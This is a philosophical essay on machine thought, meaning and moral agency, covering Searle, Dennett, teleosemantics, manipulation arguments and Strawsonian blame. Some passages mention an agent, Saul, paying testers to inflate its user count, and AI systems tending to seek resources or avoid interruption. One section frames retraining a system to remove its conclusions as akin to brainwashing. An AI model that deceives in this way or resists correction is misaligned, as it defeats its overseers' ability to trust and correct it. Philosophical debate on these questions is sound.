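Searle allows that a machine could think, because he regards human beings as machines of a kind, but he denies that anything could think merely by running a program. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) defends this denial with the Chinese room thought experiment. If he is right, a machine running a program could produce the sentence "I must keep my promise" without the sentence meaning anything to it. A better program would then bring the machine no closer to governing itself by a principle.

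### The Chinese room

Searle was responding to claims about a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one of Searle's examples, a restaurant serves a man a burnt hamburger and he storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story leaves this out. Searle uses "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program literally understands such a story.

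Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with sheets of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English. The rules tell him which characters to pass out in response to which others, and he recognises the characters only by their shapes. He does not know that the people outside are sending him stories and questions. In time he follows the rules so well that his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he still understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it does not understand Chinese either.

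The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* sets out the premises as Searle gave them in 1990:

1. Programs are formal, which means that they deal with symbols only by their shapes.
2. Minds have contents, since thoughts are about things.
3. Manipulating symbols by their shapes neither constitutes content nor is enough to produce it.
4. So running a program neither constitutes a mind nor is enough to produce one.

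Searle uses the room to support the third premise, but a simpler example also supports it. A program that adds 12 and 30 runs exactly the same way whether the numbers count sheep or pounds, so the program alone cannot determine which of them the numbers are about.

A running program is more than a set of rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports how the philosopher David Chalmers parodied Searle's argument that symbols are not enough for meaning. By the same reasoning, nobody could make a crumbly cake by following a recipe, because a recipe is only a string of symbols and symbols are not enough for crumbliness. Searle could reply that a baker also needs flour and butter, and ask what plays their part in a computer. The most promising answer is the computer's connections with the world, which could determine whether it is counting sheep or pounds.

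The best-known objection to Searle is the systems reply. The man in the room is one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the sheets of paper, and perhaps the whole system understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese.

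But something inside a person can do what the person cannot. The philosopher Jack Copeland points out that parts of our brains may solve the equations that enable us to catch a cricket ball, though few of us could solve them ourselves. David Cole adds that if someone asked in Chinese what the room's occupant had for breakfast, the answer would not draw on Searle's memories or opinions. If anyone understood the question, it would be someone other than Searle, so his failure to understand does not show that nobody does. But Searle fairly complains that defenders of the systems reply just assume that somebody does.

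Supporters of the robot reply would put the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols had causal connections with real hamburgers. Searle imagines himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some he sends out move the robot's arms, but he knows none of this and understands no more than before. He also says that the reply concedes his main point, that a program alone is not enough for understanding, because it adds connections to the world. Functionalists who already require such connections can accept this. Searle's ignorance inside the robot also proves little because, as before, a part may lack understanding that the whole system has, just as a nerve fibre in the eye does not know what it is helping a person to see.

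Searle also argues, independently of the Chinese room, that because brains cause minds, anything else that causes minds must have causal powers equal to those of a brain. He describes this claim as trivial, and it does not exclude machines. A helicopter must match a bird's power to stay in the air, but it does not need feathers. Searle considers it an empirical question whether other materials could produce thought, like whether anything could carry out photosynthesis without chlorophyll, and he allows that Martians might think with brains made of different stuff. So the Chinese room does not support the view that only living tissue can think, and someone could accept everything Searle says about programs and still expect engineers to build a thinking machine.

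### A coin machine in Panama

The word "eggs" on a shopping list is about eggs only because people use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. The shopper's thought that she needs eggs seems to be about eggs without anyone having to interpret it. Searle calls this kind of intentionality intrinsic, and other philosophers call it original. Searle thinks that any meaning a computer's symbols have comes from its programmers and users. Daniel Dennett agrees about simple machines, but denies that human beings are any different.

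Dennett's example is an American drinks machine that tests coins. When a customer inserts a quarter, the machine enters a certain state and accepts the coin. Its owners treat that state as meaning "this is a US quarter". A metal disc of the right size and weight can put the machine into the same state, which counts as a mistake.

Suppose the owners ship the machine to Panama. For years, American mints made Panama's quarter-balboas from the same blanks as US quarters, and standard machines could not tell the two apart. In Panama, the accepting state means "this is a quarter-balboa", and accepting a US quarter is a mistake, though nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thinks that if someone chose the machine for Panama because it could detect balboas, the first balboa it accepts there is already a correct detection, but that if it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing.

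Hardly anyone objects to this account of a coin machine, and Dennett's next example is meant to extend it to people. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you arrange to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. To protect the capsule, you build a robot that can carry it, find energy, avoid danger and form alliances with other robots. You will be unconscious, so the robot must make its own plans. It may make bad ones, and another robot might persuade it to abandon you. A believer in original intentionality would say that all the robot's meanings derive from your purpose in building it. But according to the biologist Richard Dawkins, living bodies are survival machines that natural selection has shaped to preserve genes. Dennett concludes that if the robot's meanings are derived, ours are too.

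He draws two unwelcome consequences: people have no special authority about what their own thoughts mean, and when the facts about selection and use fit two interpretations of a thought equally well, there is no deeper fact about which one is right.

The weak point in the argument is the word "derived". A shopping list derives its meaning from the thoughts of the person who wrote it, but natural selection has no thoughts from which human meaning could derive. Dennett answers that selection can favour a design for one reason rather than another without representing the reason. But if meaning can arise from a process that has none, it may begin in human thoughts, and that is a good reason to call their meaning original.

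Dennett's comparison still helps a defender of machines, because it shows that being shaped for a purpose does not stop a thing's states from having meaning of their own. This holds even when the shaping is done by humans, who, unlike natural selection, have purposes in mind. Shepherds bred collies for their own purposes, favouring dogs that noticed straying sheep. Yet when a collie sees a ewe leave the flock, its perception is about the ewe, whether or not a shepherd interprets it that way.

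### Meaning from a history of selection

Teleosemantic theories hold that the meaning of a state depends on its function, and that its function depends on why states of that kind have persisted. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping is what helped earlier animals survive. Similarly, a signal in a frog's brain can mean that a fly is nearby if such signals persisted because they led frogs to flies.

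A teleosemantic theory explains how the frog can make a mistake. If someone tosses a lead pellet past it, the same signal occurs and the frog snaps. If the signal's meaning depended only on what causes it, the signal would mean "fly or pellet", and the frog would never be wrong. On the teleosemantic theory, snapping at the pellet is a mistake because catching pellets did not help frogs to survive. The theory is less successful at determining exactly what the signal means, because "fly", "food" and "small dark moving thing" all fit the frog's history to some extent.

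The philosopher Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment tests whether meaning depends on history. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, it turns the tree into a molecule-for-molecule copy of him. The copy walks to his house, greets his friends and appears to write philosophy. Davidson denied that Swampman could recognise the friends, because Swampman had never met them, and concluded that Swampman meant nothing by his words.

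Swampman resembles Block's newly created duplicate, who, according to a functionalist, has principles that nobody taught him. For a strict teleosemanticist, Swampman's states have no functions when he first appears, so he has no thoughts. This is hard to believe. If a lorry came towards him, he would shout and jump out of the way, and the most natural explanation would be that he saw it coming. A teleosemanticist can answer that history determines whether a state has meaning, just as chemical composition determines whether a liquid is water, so Swampman's states only resemble thoughts. But chemical composition explains how water behaves, whereas Swampman would behave exactly like Davidson without having Davidson's past.

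Even if teleosemanticists are right about Swampman, a trained machine differs from him because it has a past. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Fred Dretske compared the states of artificial systems to counterfeit money, which may look perfect but has the wrong origin. But he also thought learning could give a state real content. On his account, a machine could apparently have beliefs after learning in the right way, but not when it was first built.

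### Does training count as selection?

In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable and learns the patterns in their signals. It then cuts the cable and answers both of them. It has never seen a coconut, and it seems to mean nothing by the word. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière use the octopus to present the case against language models and then try to answer it. They ask how vectors, the lists of numbers with which a model represents text, could be about anything except other numbers.

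In a 2026 post about the paper for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière state two conditions for a state inside a system to be about something in the world:

- The state carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long and indirect chain.
- The state has persisted, through evolution, learning or training, because carrying that information helped the system.

Models can meet the first condition by learning from text, because the people who wrote the text lived in the world and wrote about it. Most people know about quarks and ancient cities only through other people's accounts. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a model into a helpful and accurate chatbot. Suppose a state inside the model helps it answer correctly that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Training preserves that state because it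 leads to correct answers, and whether an answer is correct depends on Australia, not just on patterns in text.

They suggest more tentatively that learning to predict text may sometimes be enough without fine-tuning. Researchers have trained models to predict legal moves in a board game and found internal states that track the pieces' positions and affect the models' predictions. Those states apparently developed because tracking the board made prediction easier.

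Training selects by adjusting the strengths of connections in one network, without the reproduction and death involved in natural selection. This difference matters less than whether a state persists because of what it tracks, since teleosemanticists already accept that learning can give states functions within a single lifetime.

It is harder to say *what* a model's states track. Suppose that the people who rate a model's answers mistakenly believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Training would then favour a state that led the model to say "Sydney". Perhaps such training selects for agreement with the raters, and for truth only when the raters are right. The frog's problem is similar, since its state might track flies or just small dark moving things. Truth and approval are easier to distinguish when a model's output is tested against the world, as when a program crashes or a robot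 drops a cup. Coelho Mollo and Millière find recent robot models especially interesting because their training connects what they perceive and do with whether they succeed.

Whether a model tracks truth or approval is crucial to its moral autonomy. A state that makes a model call an action unfair may track unfairness, or it may track what raters dislike. An agent with only the second kind of state could be very reliable among decent people, but it would govern itself by their disapproval, not by a principle of fairness. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that what a model's states represent might not match human concepts at all. They also say that having states about the world does not imply having a mind, understanding language or being conscious.

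One reader of the post objected that engineers tune even a simple controller, such as the one in a thermostat, until it succeeds, and that in both cases human beings decide what counts as success. Human beings also decide what counts as success for the collie, so that point cannot show that the meaning belongs to someone else. The point about tuning is a fair warning that this kind of meaning may not amount to much. A thermostat's state might be about the temperature in the required sense, but nobody would say that the thermostat has principles.

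### Meaning from consciousness

Some philosophers think these theories leave out what makes something a thought. Anderson (2012), in *Machine Intentionality, the Moral Status of Machines, and the Composition Problem*, uses "phenomenal intentionality" for the view that genuine, underived meaning requires actual or possible conscious experience. Including possible experience allows for the beliefs people keep during dreamless sleep, such as the belief that Lima is in Peru. Searle comes close to this view because he identifies intrinsic intentionality with conscious intentionality.

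The two theories disagree about Swampman and may disagree about language models:

| | Swampman on his first day | A fine-tuned language model that feels nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Teleosemantics** | No thoughts about anything, because he has no history | States about the world, if training counts as selection |
| **Phenomenal intentionality** | Thoughts like Davidson's, if he is conscious | No meaning of its own |

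Anderson tests theories that leave out consciousness with a thought experiment about a robot called Robby. In 2050, John sends Robby to a distant planet to mine a medicinal compound. When the compound's price collapses, John moves Robby to another planet, where by luck the same sensors detect a valuable solvent. Robby still says it is mining the medicine, so John buys a three-dollar translation device and fits it between Robby's language system and its voice. Everyone now hears Robby talk about the solvent. A second device reverses the translation for what Robby hears, so Robby never notices the change.

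Whether Robby wants to mine the medicine or the solvent seems to depend on whether the translation devices are parts of Robby or merely attachments. Anderson argues that a theory limited to functions and causal connections cannot settle this without an arbitrary choice.

Anderson then imagines kidnapping his neighbour Sally and taking her to a planet where she misperceives her surroundings. She believes she is at home growing flowers, but she is mining a compound that will make him rich. He also puts translation devices in her brain. It would be outrageous to say that he had given Sally a desire to mine. Anderson thinks the difference is that Sally is an object of moral concern, and concludes that a machine must have moral status before it can have genuine beliefs. On the utilitarian theory he starts from, moral status depends on being able to feel things like pleasure and pain.

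Sally's case shows that the words other people hear do not determine what someone wants. But her history explains this at least as well as her moral status does. She learned her words for flowers from flowers, and her wish to grow them developed through years of gardening. Her kidnapper's plans do not change that. Robby's states are easier to reinterpret because John chose them for one job and then found another use for them, as the owners of the coin machine did. A robot that had formed its own interests over many years might be as hard to reinterpret as Sally.

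Consciousness also seems unable to fix a thought's meaning by itself. Suppose one woman has met a man and another has met his identical twin. The women picture the men in exactly the same way, and thinking about them feels the same to both. Yet each is thinking about the man she met. Experience may be necessary for thought, but something else has to connect the thought with one man rather than his brother.

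If experience *is* necessary, it is difficult to find out whether a language model has it, and asking the model does not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a 2024 conversation in which ChatGPT first said that it understood English and later, when the questions turned to Searle, said that it lacked genuine comprehension. Its training text must have contained both opinions many times, so neither answer is good evidence.

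### Do a chatbot's words refer?

A pupil who hears about Napoleon in a history lesson can then refer to him, although she will never meet him and may get most of the facts wrong. According to a theory that Saul Kripke made famous, she can do this because a chain of speakers connects her use of the name to the man. If waves happened to leave marks in the sand that looked like "Napoleon", the marks would refer to nobody.

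*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) describes how Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this idea to language models. They argue that a model learns from words people have already used to refer to things, not from bare strings of letters, so its own words may belong to the same chains as the pupil's. Steffen Koch reaches a similar conclusion about names and some general terms. This is a good answer to the worry that a model has never seen what it writes about. It even applies to the octopus, since the castaways had used "coconut" to refer to coconuts before the octopus took over.

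It does not show that the meaning is the model's own. A photocopy of a history book also contains the name "Napoleon", which refers to the same man, but the photocopier means nothing by it. Kripke also required the pupil to intend to use the name for the person her teacher was talking about. If the chatbot needs such an intention, we must again ask whether any of its states are about anything. Baker would add that the intention requires a first-person perspective.

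Rhee tries to say what a system needs besides a place in the chain. We judge whether other people refer to Paris by whether they can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, answer questions, accept corrections and return to the subject later, not by looking inside them. Rhee calls this organised pattern a referential profile. He argues that training turns the patterns people have left in language into stable numerical relations, which then affect what the model writes. Rhee still credits models only with derivative reference, because their reference depends on human dealings with the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about which kind of grounding is at issue, but considers the problem unsolved.

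"Derivative" can describe where a meaning came from or what it still depends on. A child gets the word "fair" from her parents, so her meaning is derivative in the first sense. But she soon applies it to cases they never mentioned, including their treatment of her brother, and she no longer needs them to interpret it. A sentence in a book always depends on a reader to interpret it. Saul is somewhere between the two. Its plan about testers came from a model trained on other people's words, but if the plan guided the purchase, it led to payments to real testers whether or not anyone read the log.

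### Whose aims are they?

A machine's thoughts might be about the world in their own right and still serve someone else's purposes. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, uses Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts to argue that the aims of AI systems come from outside them. An oak grows and reproduces because of something in the oak. A bed is for sleeping on only because people make and use it for that, and its tendency to burn comes from the wood, not from its being a bed. Fourie classes AI systems as artefacts because people impose ends on them through design, training and deployment, even when the systems modify themselves.

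On this account, a system does not acquire aims of its own just by working out how to achieve the ones it has. Aristotle called something hypothetically necessary if an end requires it, as a saw must be made of something hard if it is to cut wood. Fourie uses this idea to explain why a system with a long task will tend to seek resources or avoid interruption, even if nobody told it to. These secondary aims come from the imposed one, much as Saul's interest in testers came from its instruction to grow the business.

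This is a convincing account of where such aims come from, but an aim can come from outside and later become one's own. Suppose a girl's parents make her practise the piano every day. She hates it at eight, but by eighteen she would not give it up for anyone. Nobody would say she is still pursuing her parents' aim. To show that machines are different, a critic needs an account of when an imposed aim becomes one's own. Philosophers of free will have looked for such an account by imagining people whose values others have manipulated.

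### Beth and the brainwashers

Alfred Mele imagines two equally talented philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works twelve hours a day because she loves philosophy above everything else, while Beth has other interests. Their dean wants more publications, so he hires brainwashers to give Beth, without her knowledge, values just like Ann's. Beth wakes up devoted to her work, and when she reflects on this devotion, she wholeheartedly approves of it.

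Anyone who judges autonomy only by a person's present psychology has to say that Beth is as autonomous as Ann. Mele disagrees because of Beth's history. The brainwashers bypassed her ability to control her own mental life. His condition is that a person's values did not come about in a way that bypassed such abilities, and the person need not have chosen them.

In 2019, Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä used Mele's account to argue that robots cannot be autonomous because, even if a robot had every ability that moral agency requires, its values would come from engineers, as Beth's come from the brainwashers. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, concludes that systems people design generally lack autonomy, but that some special kinds of design might produce it. Gudmunsen thinks that a moral agent must be both autonomous and able to respond to moral reasons, and that present methods do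 not give a machine both. For example, a machine that relies on someone else's moral judgement may respond to the right reasons without being responsible for what it does. Gudmunsen's preferred solution is to let artificial agents evolve.

Unlike a new machine, Beth already had values and the ability to reflect on them, and the brainwashers overrode both. A machine has neither before its first training, so there is nothing to bypass. The same is true of a newborn baby, so if Mele's condition is right, a machine's first values may meet it as easily as a child's. Retraining is more worrying. If a company trained out a principle that its machine already held, the machine would be much more like Beth.

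Derk Pereboom's manipulation argument makes it harder still to treat machines as a special case. In each of four stories, a man commits murder for selfish reasons after thinking it over:

1. Neuroscientists control his reasoning from moment to moment.
2. Neuroscientists designed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly, and have not interfered since.
3. His family and community trained him to reason selfishly when he was too young to resist.
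4. He grew up normally, in a world where earlier causes determine everything people do.

Pereboom thinks that the man does not deserve blame in the first story, and that no difference between one story and the next is large enough to change this. He concludes that if earlier causes determine everything we do, nobody deserves blame. Many philosophers reject this conclusion. They argue that the man is responsible in the fourth story, so he must also be responsible in at least some of the other stories. For machines, the important step is from the second story to the third. A critic who thinks that design rules out autonomy but upbringing does not has to find a difference between those two stories.

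### What to say about the child

The child resembles the machine in some respects and differs from it in others:

| | Beth | An ordinarily raised child | A language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Earlier values to override** | Yes | None at birth | None before its first training, perhaps some before retraining |
| **Someone intended the result** | In detail | In outline | In outline |
| **Chance to object during the process** | None | More every year | Little or none |
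| **Ability to revise the values later** | As much as Ann has | Usually considerable | Limited, unless its makers provide for it |

The brainwashers' intentions do not explain why Beth's values are not her own. Parents may be just as determined that their daughter will be honest, and if she is, her honesty still belongs to her. Unpredictability would not make Beth's values her own either. If the dean's brainwashers had used a machine that picked new values for her at random, nobody would have chosen her devotion to philosophy, but it would be no more her own. This is a problem for anyone who thinks evolution can secure autonomy merely because it removes the designer. Evolution would have to produce agents that could examine their values, and if it did, training might be able to do the same.

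The chance to object may better distinguish a child's upbringing from a model's training. At three, a girl shares her toys because her father tells her to. At seven she asks why she should, and at fourteen she argues that he does not share much himself. Her later values therefore depend partly on her own judgement, even though other people formed the judgement she started with. Training usually changes a model's connections regardless of how the model would respond if asked about the change.

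A defender of machine autonomy does better to admit that history matters than to claim that present abilities are enough, because the second view makes Beth autonomous, which is hard to accept. The defender then needs to explain how a child's values become her own, although other people gave them to her before she could agree. It is not enough to point out that children do not choose their values, because that is equally true of a boy whose parents raise him in a sect and teach him that doubt is a sin. The girl differs from him because her upbringing taught her to question what she learned, including what her parents most wanted her to believe. This explanation does not depend on flesh or birth, so it can apply to a machine, but only to one whose training lets it examine its principles and act on what it concludes.

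It also sets a condition on how people treat the machine afterwards. Parents who dislike their grown daughter's conclusions can argue with her, but she may not change her mind, whereas a company can retrain its system until the conclusions go away. If the company does this whenever it disagrees, the system is in Beth's position, however closely its first training resembled an upbringing.

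## What the answer decides: belief, intention and blame applied to machines

When a company retrains a system because it dislikes the system's conclusions, it is changing someone's mind if words such as "believes" and "intends" are literally true of the system, and adjusting a product if they are not.

People attributed beliefs and intentions to machines long before language models. A chess player may say that her computer wants to bring its queen out early, and plan her defence accordingly. Dennett calls this the intentional stance: you predict a thing's behaviour by supposing that it has the beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation, and working out what it would be rational for it to do. With a chess program, this is far quicker than reading the code. But a gardener can also predict which way a seedling will bend by supposing that it wants light, so successful prediction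 does not show that a thing literally has beliefs or desires.

If the right functional role is enough for belief, the calendar assistant that moved the picnic indoors may believe that it will rain in the same sense as its owner does. If belief also requires a living body or an upbringing, saying that the assistant believes this is like saying "the sun has gone down", which everybody understands although the sun has not moved. Dennett would reject this choice, because he thinks a believer is any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail by taking the intentional stance.

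The difference matters most when something goes wrong. If Saul had no intentions when it paid testers to inflate its user count, only a person could be accused of lying in any real sense.

### Intending without being to blame

Intentional psychology explains conduct by beliefs, desires and intentions. Moral psychology adds motives, conscience, responsibility and blame. A machine that qualifies for the first need not qualify for the second, as the case of small children shows. A two-year-old who hides her father's shoes so that he can't leave for work has a desire, a belief and a plan, but nobody blames her as they would blame an adult. So even if functionalists are right about belief and intention, it doesn't follow that any machine is to blame for anything.

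In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) describe a long dispute between a "functionalist" view, that a machine could be a moral agent without any beliefs or intentions, and a "standard" view, that it could not. Someone can hold this functionalist view about moral agency without accepting functionalism about the mind.

On the standard view, a moral agent must be rational, free and conscious. Deborah Johnson, one of its main defenders, says that an agent's own beliefs and desires must give it a reason to act and must directly cause what its body does. She thinks that computers have no such states, so they behave but never act. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders ask for much less. In their account, a moral agent:

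- interacts with its surroundings;
- can change itself without an immediate outside cause;
- can alter how it does this in the light of its interactions.

A spam filter that revises its own rules overnight, based on which messages people have rescued from the spam folder, seems to meet all three conditions. It can also do harm, for example by discarding a job offer. Floridi and Sanders regard such agents as sources of good or evil that people may need to correct or reprogram, but they do not blame them, so calling the filter a moral agent is less absurd than it sounds. Johnson could agree that the filter caused harm and needs correcting. Much of the disagreement is about which of two things to call "moral agency", and Behdadi and Munthe suspect the same of the whole debate.

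If a machine can be an agent without being open to blame, then perhaps nobody is to blame when it does wrong in a way its makers could not have predicted. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Some have tried to close it by holding machines responsible because doing so serves a social purpose, whether or not the machines are moral agents. Behdadi and Munthe ask whether we should also hold infants responsible whenever that would be useful.

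One proposal is to stop asking what moral agency requires and ask instead how far to include machines in the practices by which people hold one another responsible. Its proponents admit that a difficulty remains, since any criterion strict enough to keep machines out may also exclude some human beings who should be included.

The proposal probably can't avoid the old question of understanding. When a court considers whether to try a confused old man, it is making a practical decision about including him in a practice, but it bases that decision on what he understood.

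### Does blame require feeling?

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that blame requires sentience, by which she means at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. In philosophy, a zombie is an exact physical duplicate of a person that has no experiences. It gives to charity, betrays its friends and apologises, and feels nothing throughout. Suppose you ask a zombie to get off your foot because it is hurting you, and it steps back. Véliz doubts that it is responding to your reason, since it has never felt pain. Her argument is roughly this:

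1. Only something that can act for moral reasons is morally responsible.
2. To act for a moral reason, an agent must value something, such as another person's not being hurt.
3. Something that feels nothing cannot value anything.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. So algorithms are not morally responsible.

According to Véliz, what people call an algorithm's values are at most weighted items on a list. She cites programs that find customers for expensive, low-quality American colleges by looking for people in poor areas who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. Such a program can't wonder whether it is wrong to prey on these people, or quit to do more honest work.

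Véliz also wrote that we can't persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons and can only program it differently. That is out of date, since a chatbot may decline to write an advertisement aimed at desperate people, explain why, and change its answer when a user points out something it had missed. But this doesn't refute her argument, because a zombie would do all of this too. She accepts that genes and culture in a sense program people. But she argues that a woman with a religious upbringing may come to feel dissatisfied and change her life, whereas an algorithm has no feelings that could prompt it to change.

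The third premise carries most of the weight, and Semler denies it. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, imagines a team building a robot with everything that moral agency requires except consciousness. The robot must be able to act intentionally, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand why things are wrong. Semler argues that none of these abilities depends on experience:

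- **Acting intentionally.** Believing that Switzerland is a country does not feel like anything, though the belief may lead someone to pack her passport. Wanting a pen to write on a whiteboard need not feel like anything either.
- **Having moral concepts.** Part of the concept of pain is available only to those who have felt it. But we also think about other people's pain, and for this it is enough to know that they want it to stop, how it affects them and that causing it is bad.
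- **Responding to moral reasons.** Suppose a shorter route home would mean injuring a bystander. An agent responds to reasons if it notices this, counts it against the route and goes the other way, and would have taken the short route if the bystander had not been there.
- **Understanding.** Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in her own words and apply it to a similar case.

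The foot example favours Semler at first. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain. If a man with this condition steps off your foot because you say it hurts, he is surely responding to your reason. Véliz can reply that the man has known grief, embarrassment and delight, and that she requires only some acquaintance with pleasure and pain. She accepts that a woman who has never given birth can sympathise with one in labour.

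Semler doubts that this small store of experience explains as much as it seems to, because having been sad does not let someone understand depression, and we know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer although we cannot imagine what its suffering is like. The octopus is a weaker example than Semler needs, since we still know that what it feels is pain, and we learned what pain is partly by having it. Semler admits that nobody has found a being that understands morality without any consciousness, so the claim that one is possible remains speculative.

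Semler does establish that Véliz needs to explain what feeling adds to the knowledge that pain is bad. The natural answer is that feeling explains why anybody should mind. A being that had never minded anything might know that people avoid pain without seeing this as a reason to act. Semler replies that the robot could want other people to fare well, since the leading theory defines desire by its function and not by any feeling.

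The dispute about blame again depends on whether functionalism is right. If it is, a robot without feelings can want people to be safe and act on that want, and Véliz's third premise is hard to defend. If wanting also requires some capacity to be pleased or hurt, Semler's robot only behaves as if it wants this. So intentional and moral psychology are more closely linked than the example of the two-year-old suggests, though they are linked by desire rather than belief.

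Véliz also argues, on practical grounds, that blaming algorithms will let the people who design and sell them escape blame. That is a good reason to be careful about what we say in public, but it can't show that a machine is not responsible. If a man sends his teenage nephew to rob a shop, blaming the nephew doesn't make the uncle less guilty.

### Resentment, and what suspends it

Semler concedes that philosophers who explain responsibility by emotion may not be convinced. The best known of them is P. F. Strawson. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), he pointed out that if someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he does it out of contempt, but you will resent only the contempt. Strawson called responses like resentment, gratitude and indignation reactive attitudes, because they react to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that people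 show in what they do.

Two kinds of discovery can remove resentment. If you learn that somebody pushed the man, or that he hadn't seen your hand, you stop resenting what he did but still regard him as someone you could resent. If you learn that whoever did it is three years old or psychotic, you take what Strawson called the objective attitude, and see them as someone to manage, treat or train. People can also adopt this attitude towards ordinary adults for a while. A shop assistant at the end of a long shift may handle an abusive customer as she would a jammed till, because taking him seriously would be exhausting.

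Strawson thought that these attitudes did not rest on a theory about free will, and that we would keep them even if someone proved that earlier causes determine everything people do. Most people take the objective attitude towards machines without thinking about it. A driver whose satnav sends her into a flooded lane may shout at it, but afterwards she reports a fault.

### Lassiter's proposal

For Lassiter, a machine counts as autonomous when members of the moral community adopt these attitudes in response to its actions. He focuses on the machine's relations with people, while White focuses on how the machine is organised. Lassiter's approach fits his sympathy for 4E cognition. He also thinks it is a real possibility that a machine could be autonomous only in the way that children, or some adults with mental illnesses, are.

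One attraction of the proposal is that it fits ordinary practice, since nobody examines a neighbour's brain before being grateful to her. It also allows for degrees of responsibility, as when a family forgives a four-year-old for something it would resent in a fourteen-year-old. And holding someone responsible can help to make her responsible. Parents begin to scold a child slightly before she deserves it, and, as McGeer's account of mindshaping would predict, she becomes more responsible as a result. If people treated a machine in this way for years and it changed in response, their attitudes would have helped to make it autonomous.

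But people can also resent a printer. A man who is late for a meeting may briefly feel that it jammed on purpose. If any such reaction were enough to make a machine autonomous, the printer would be autonomous for as long as he felt that way. Lassiter could reply that one man is not the moral community, and require an attitude that lasts and that other people share.

Even a shared attitude can be misplaced. In 1457 a court at Savigny, in Burgundy, sentenced a sow to hang for killing a five-year-old boy, but returned her six piglets to their owner for lack of proof. The verdict was the considered judgement of a community's own institutions, but it did not make the sow autonomous.

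The opposite error, treating an autonomous being as if it were not autonomous, is worse. Doctors who have wrongly confined a woman to an asylum may treat everything she says, including her protests, as a symptom. They take the objective attitude towards her, but she still governs herself. Whole societies have done something similar, though not always by withholding blame. In 1788 James Madison, writing in the voice of a southerner, observed that American law treated an enslaved man as "a moral person" when it punished him for violence, and as property when it let his master sell him. Slave-owners readily resented enslaved people, but mostly withheld gratitude, apology and any recognition that those people could justly resent *them*. If resentment alone is enough for autonomy, enslaved people were autonomous because their owners resented them, and if autonomy requires the full range of attitudes,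 they were not autonomous at all. Both conclusions are false, because enslaved people were autonomous whatever their owners felt.

The natural way to repair the proposal is to count only fitting attitudes. An attitude is fitting when its object is as we see it. To fear something is to see it as dangerous, so fear of a harmless moth is not fitting, however intense it is. To resent someone is to see her as having shown ill will or disregard, so resentment is fitting only if she did. Whether resentment of a machine could be fitting depends on whether a machine can show ill will or disregard, which brings back the question about inner states that the proposal seemed to avoid.

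The standards for blaming people refer to what goes on in their minds. "She didn't know" is a statement about belief, and "he didn't mean to" is a statement about intention. Nobody could apply these excuses to a machine without deciding whether it knows or intends anything. This is true even if, as a follower of Strawson might argue, the practice of blaming has no standard outside itself.

An attitude can be useful without being fitting. If a rich man offers you money to be grateful for a favour he never did, you have a reason to try, but your gratitude still doesn't fit. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a robot has to interpret blame and respond to it to work well among people. Véliz would call punishing such a robot mere staging, since it feels nothing. Whoever is right, the usefulness of blaming a robot doesn't show that the blame fits. The robot's ability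 to learn from blame is better evidence, because it is part of what distinguishes someone we can reason with from someone we can only manage.

Even after the repair, Lassiter's proposal is valuable because it narrows the question. To resent something is to take it to have disregarded someone, which does not obviously require taking it to be made of cells. Strawson's followers can disagree about how much more resentment involves. *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots* also starts from Strawson's account and argues that human beings have a kind of moral reason that robots lack, so some paternalistic acts may be permissible for a person but not for a robot. For instance, a sister might be entitled to nag a smoker when a household robot would not be. This is plausible as long as robots remain outside the relationships in which people resent and forgive one another, but if Lassiter is right,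 it is partly up to us whether they do.

*Can machines be people* suggests a useful check on such claims: imagining someone making them seriously in ordinary life, with the face and manner that would go with them. For example, it is easy to write that a machine deserves resentment, but harder to imagine telling a colleague, in tears, that you have not yet managed to forgive the scheduling software.

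### Behaviour as evidence

In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, Danaher defends "ethical behaviourism", the view that a robot's behaviour can give us sufficient grounds for believing that we have duties towards it. We need not know what goes on inside it. If it consistently behaves like a being that has moral status, we should give it the same status. Danaher imagines a woman learning that her husband of twenty years comes from the Andromeda galaxy and has a silicon-based body. Her husband is as loving as ever, and it would be cruel to decide that he no longer matters.

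Danaher allows that consciousness may be what gives a being moral status, but thinks we can detect it only through behaviour, which for him includes the observable workings of the brain. Lassiter thinks people's attitudes *make* a machine count as autonomous, whereas Danaher treats behaviour as evidence of something that was already there. He can therefore say that societies that denied some people full moral status were wrong at the time. He can also dismiss the printer, because it doesn't behave like anything that has moral status.

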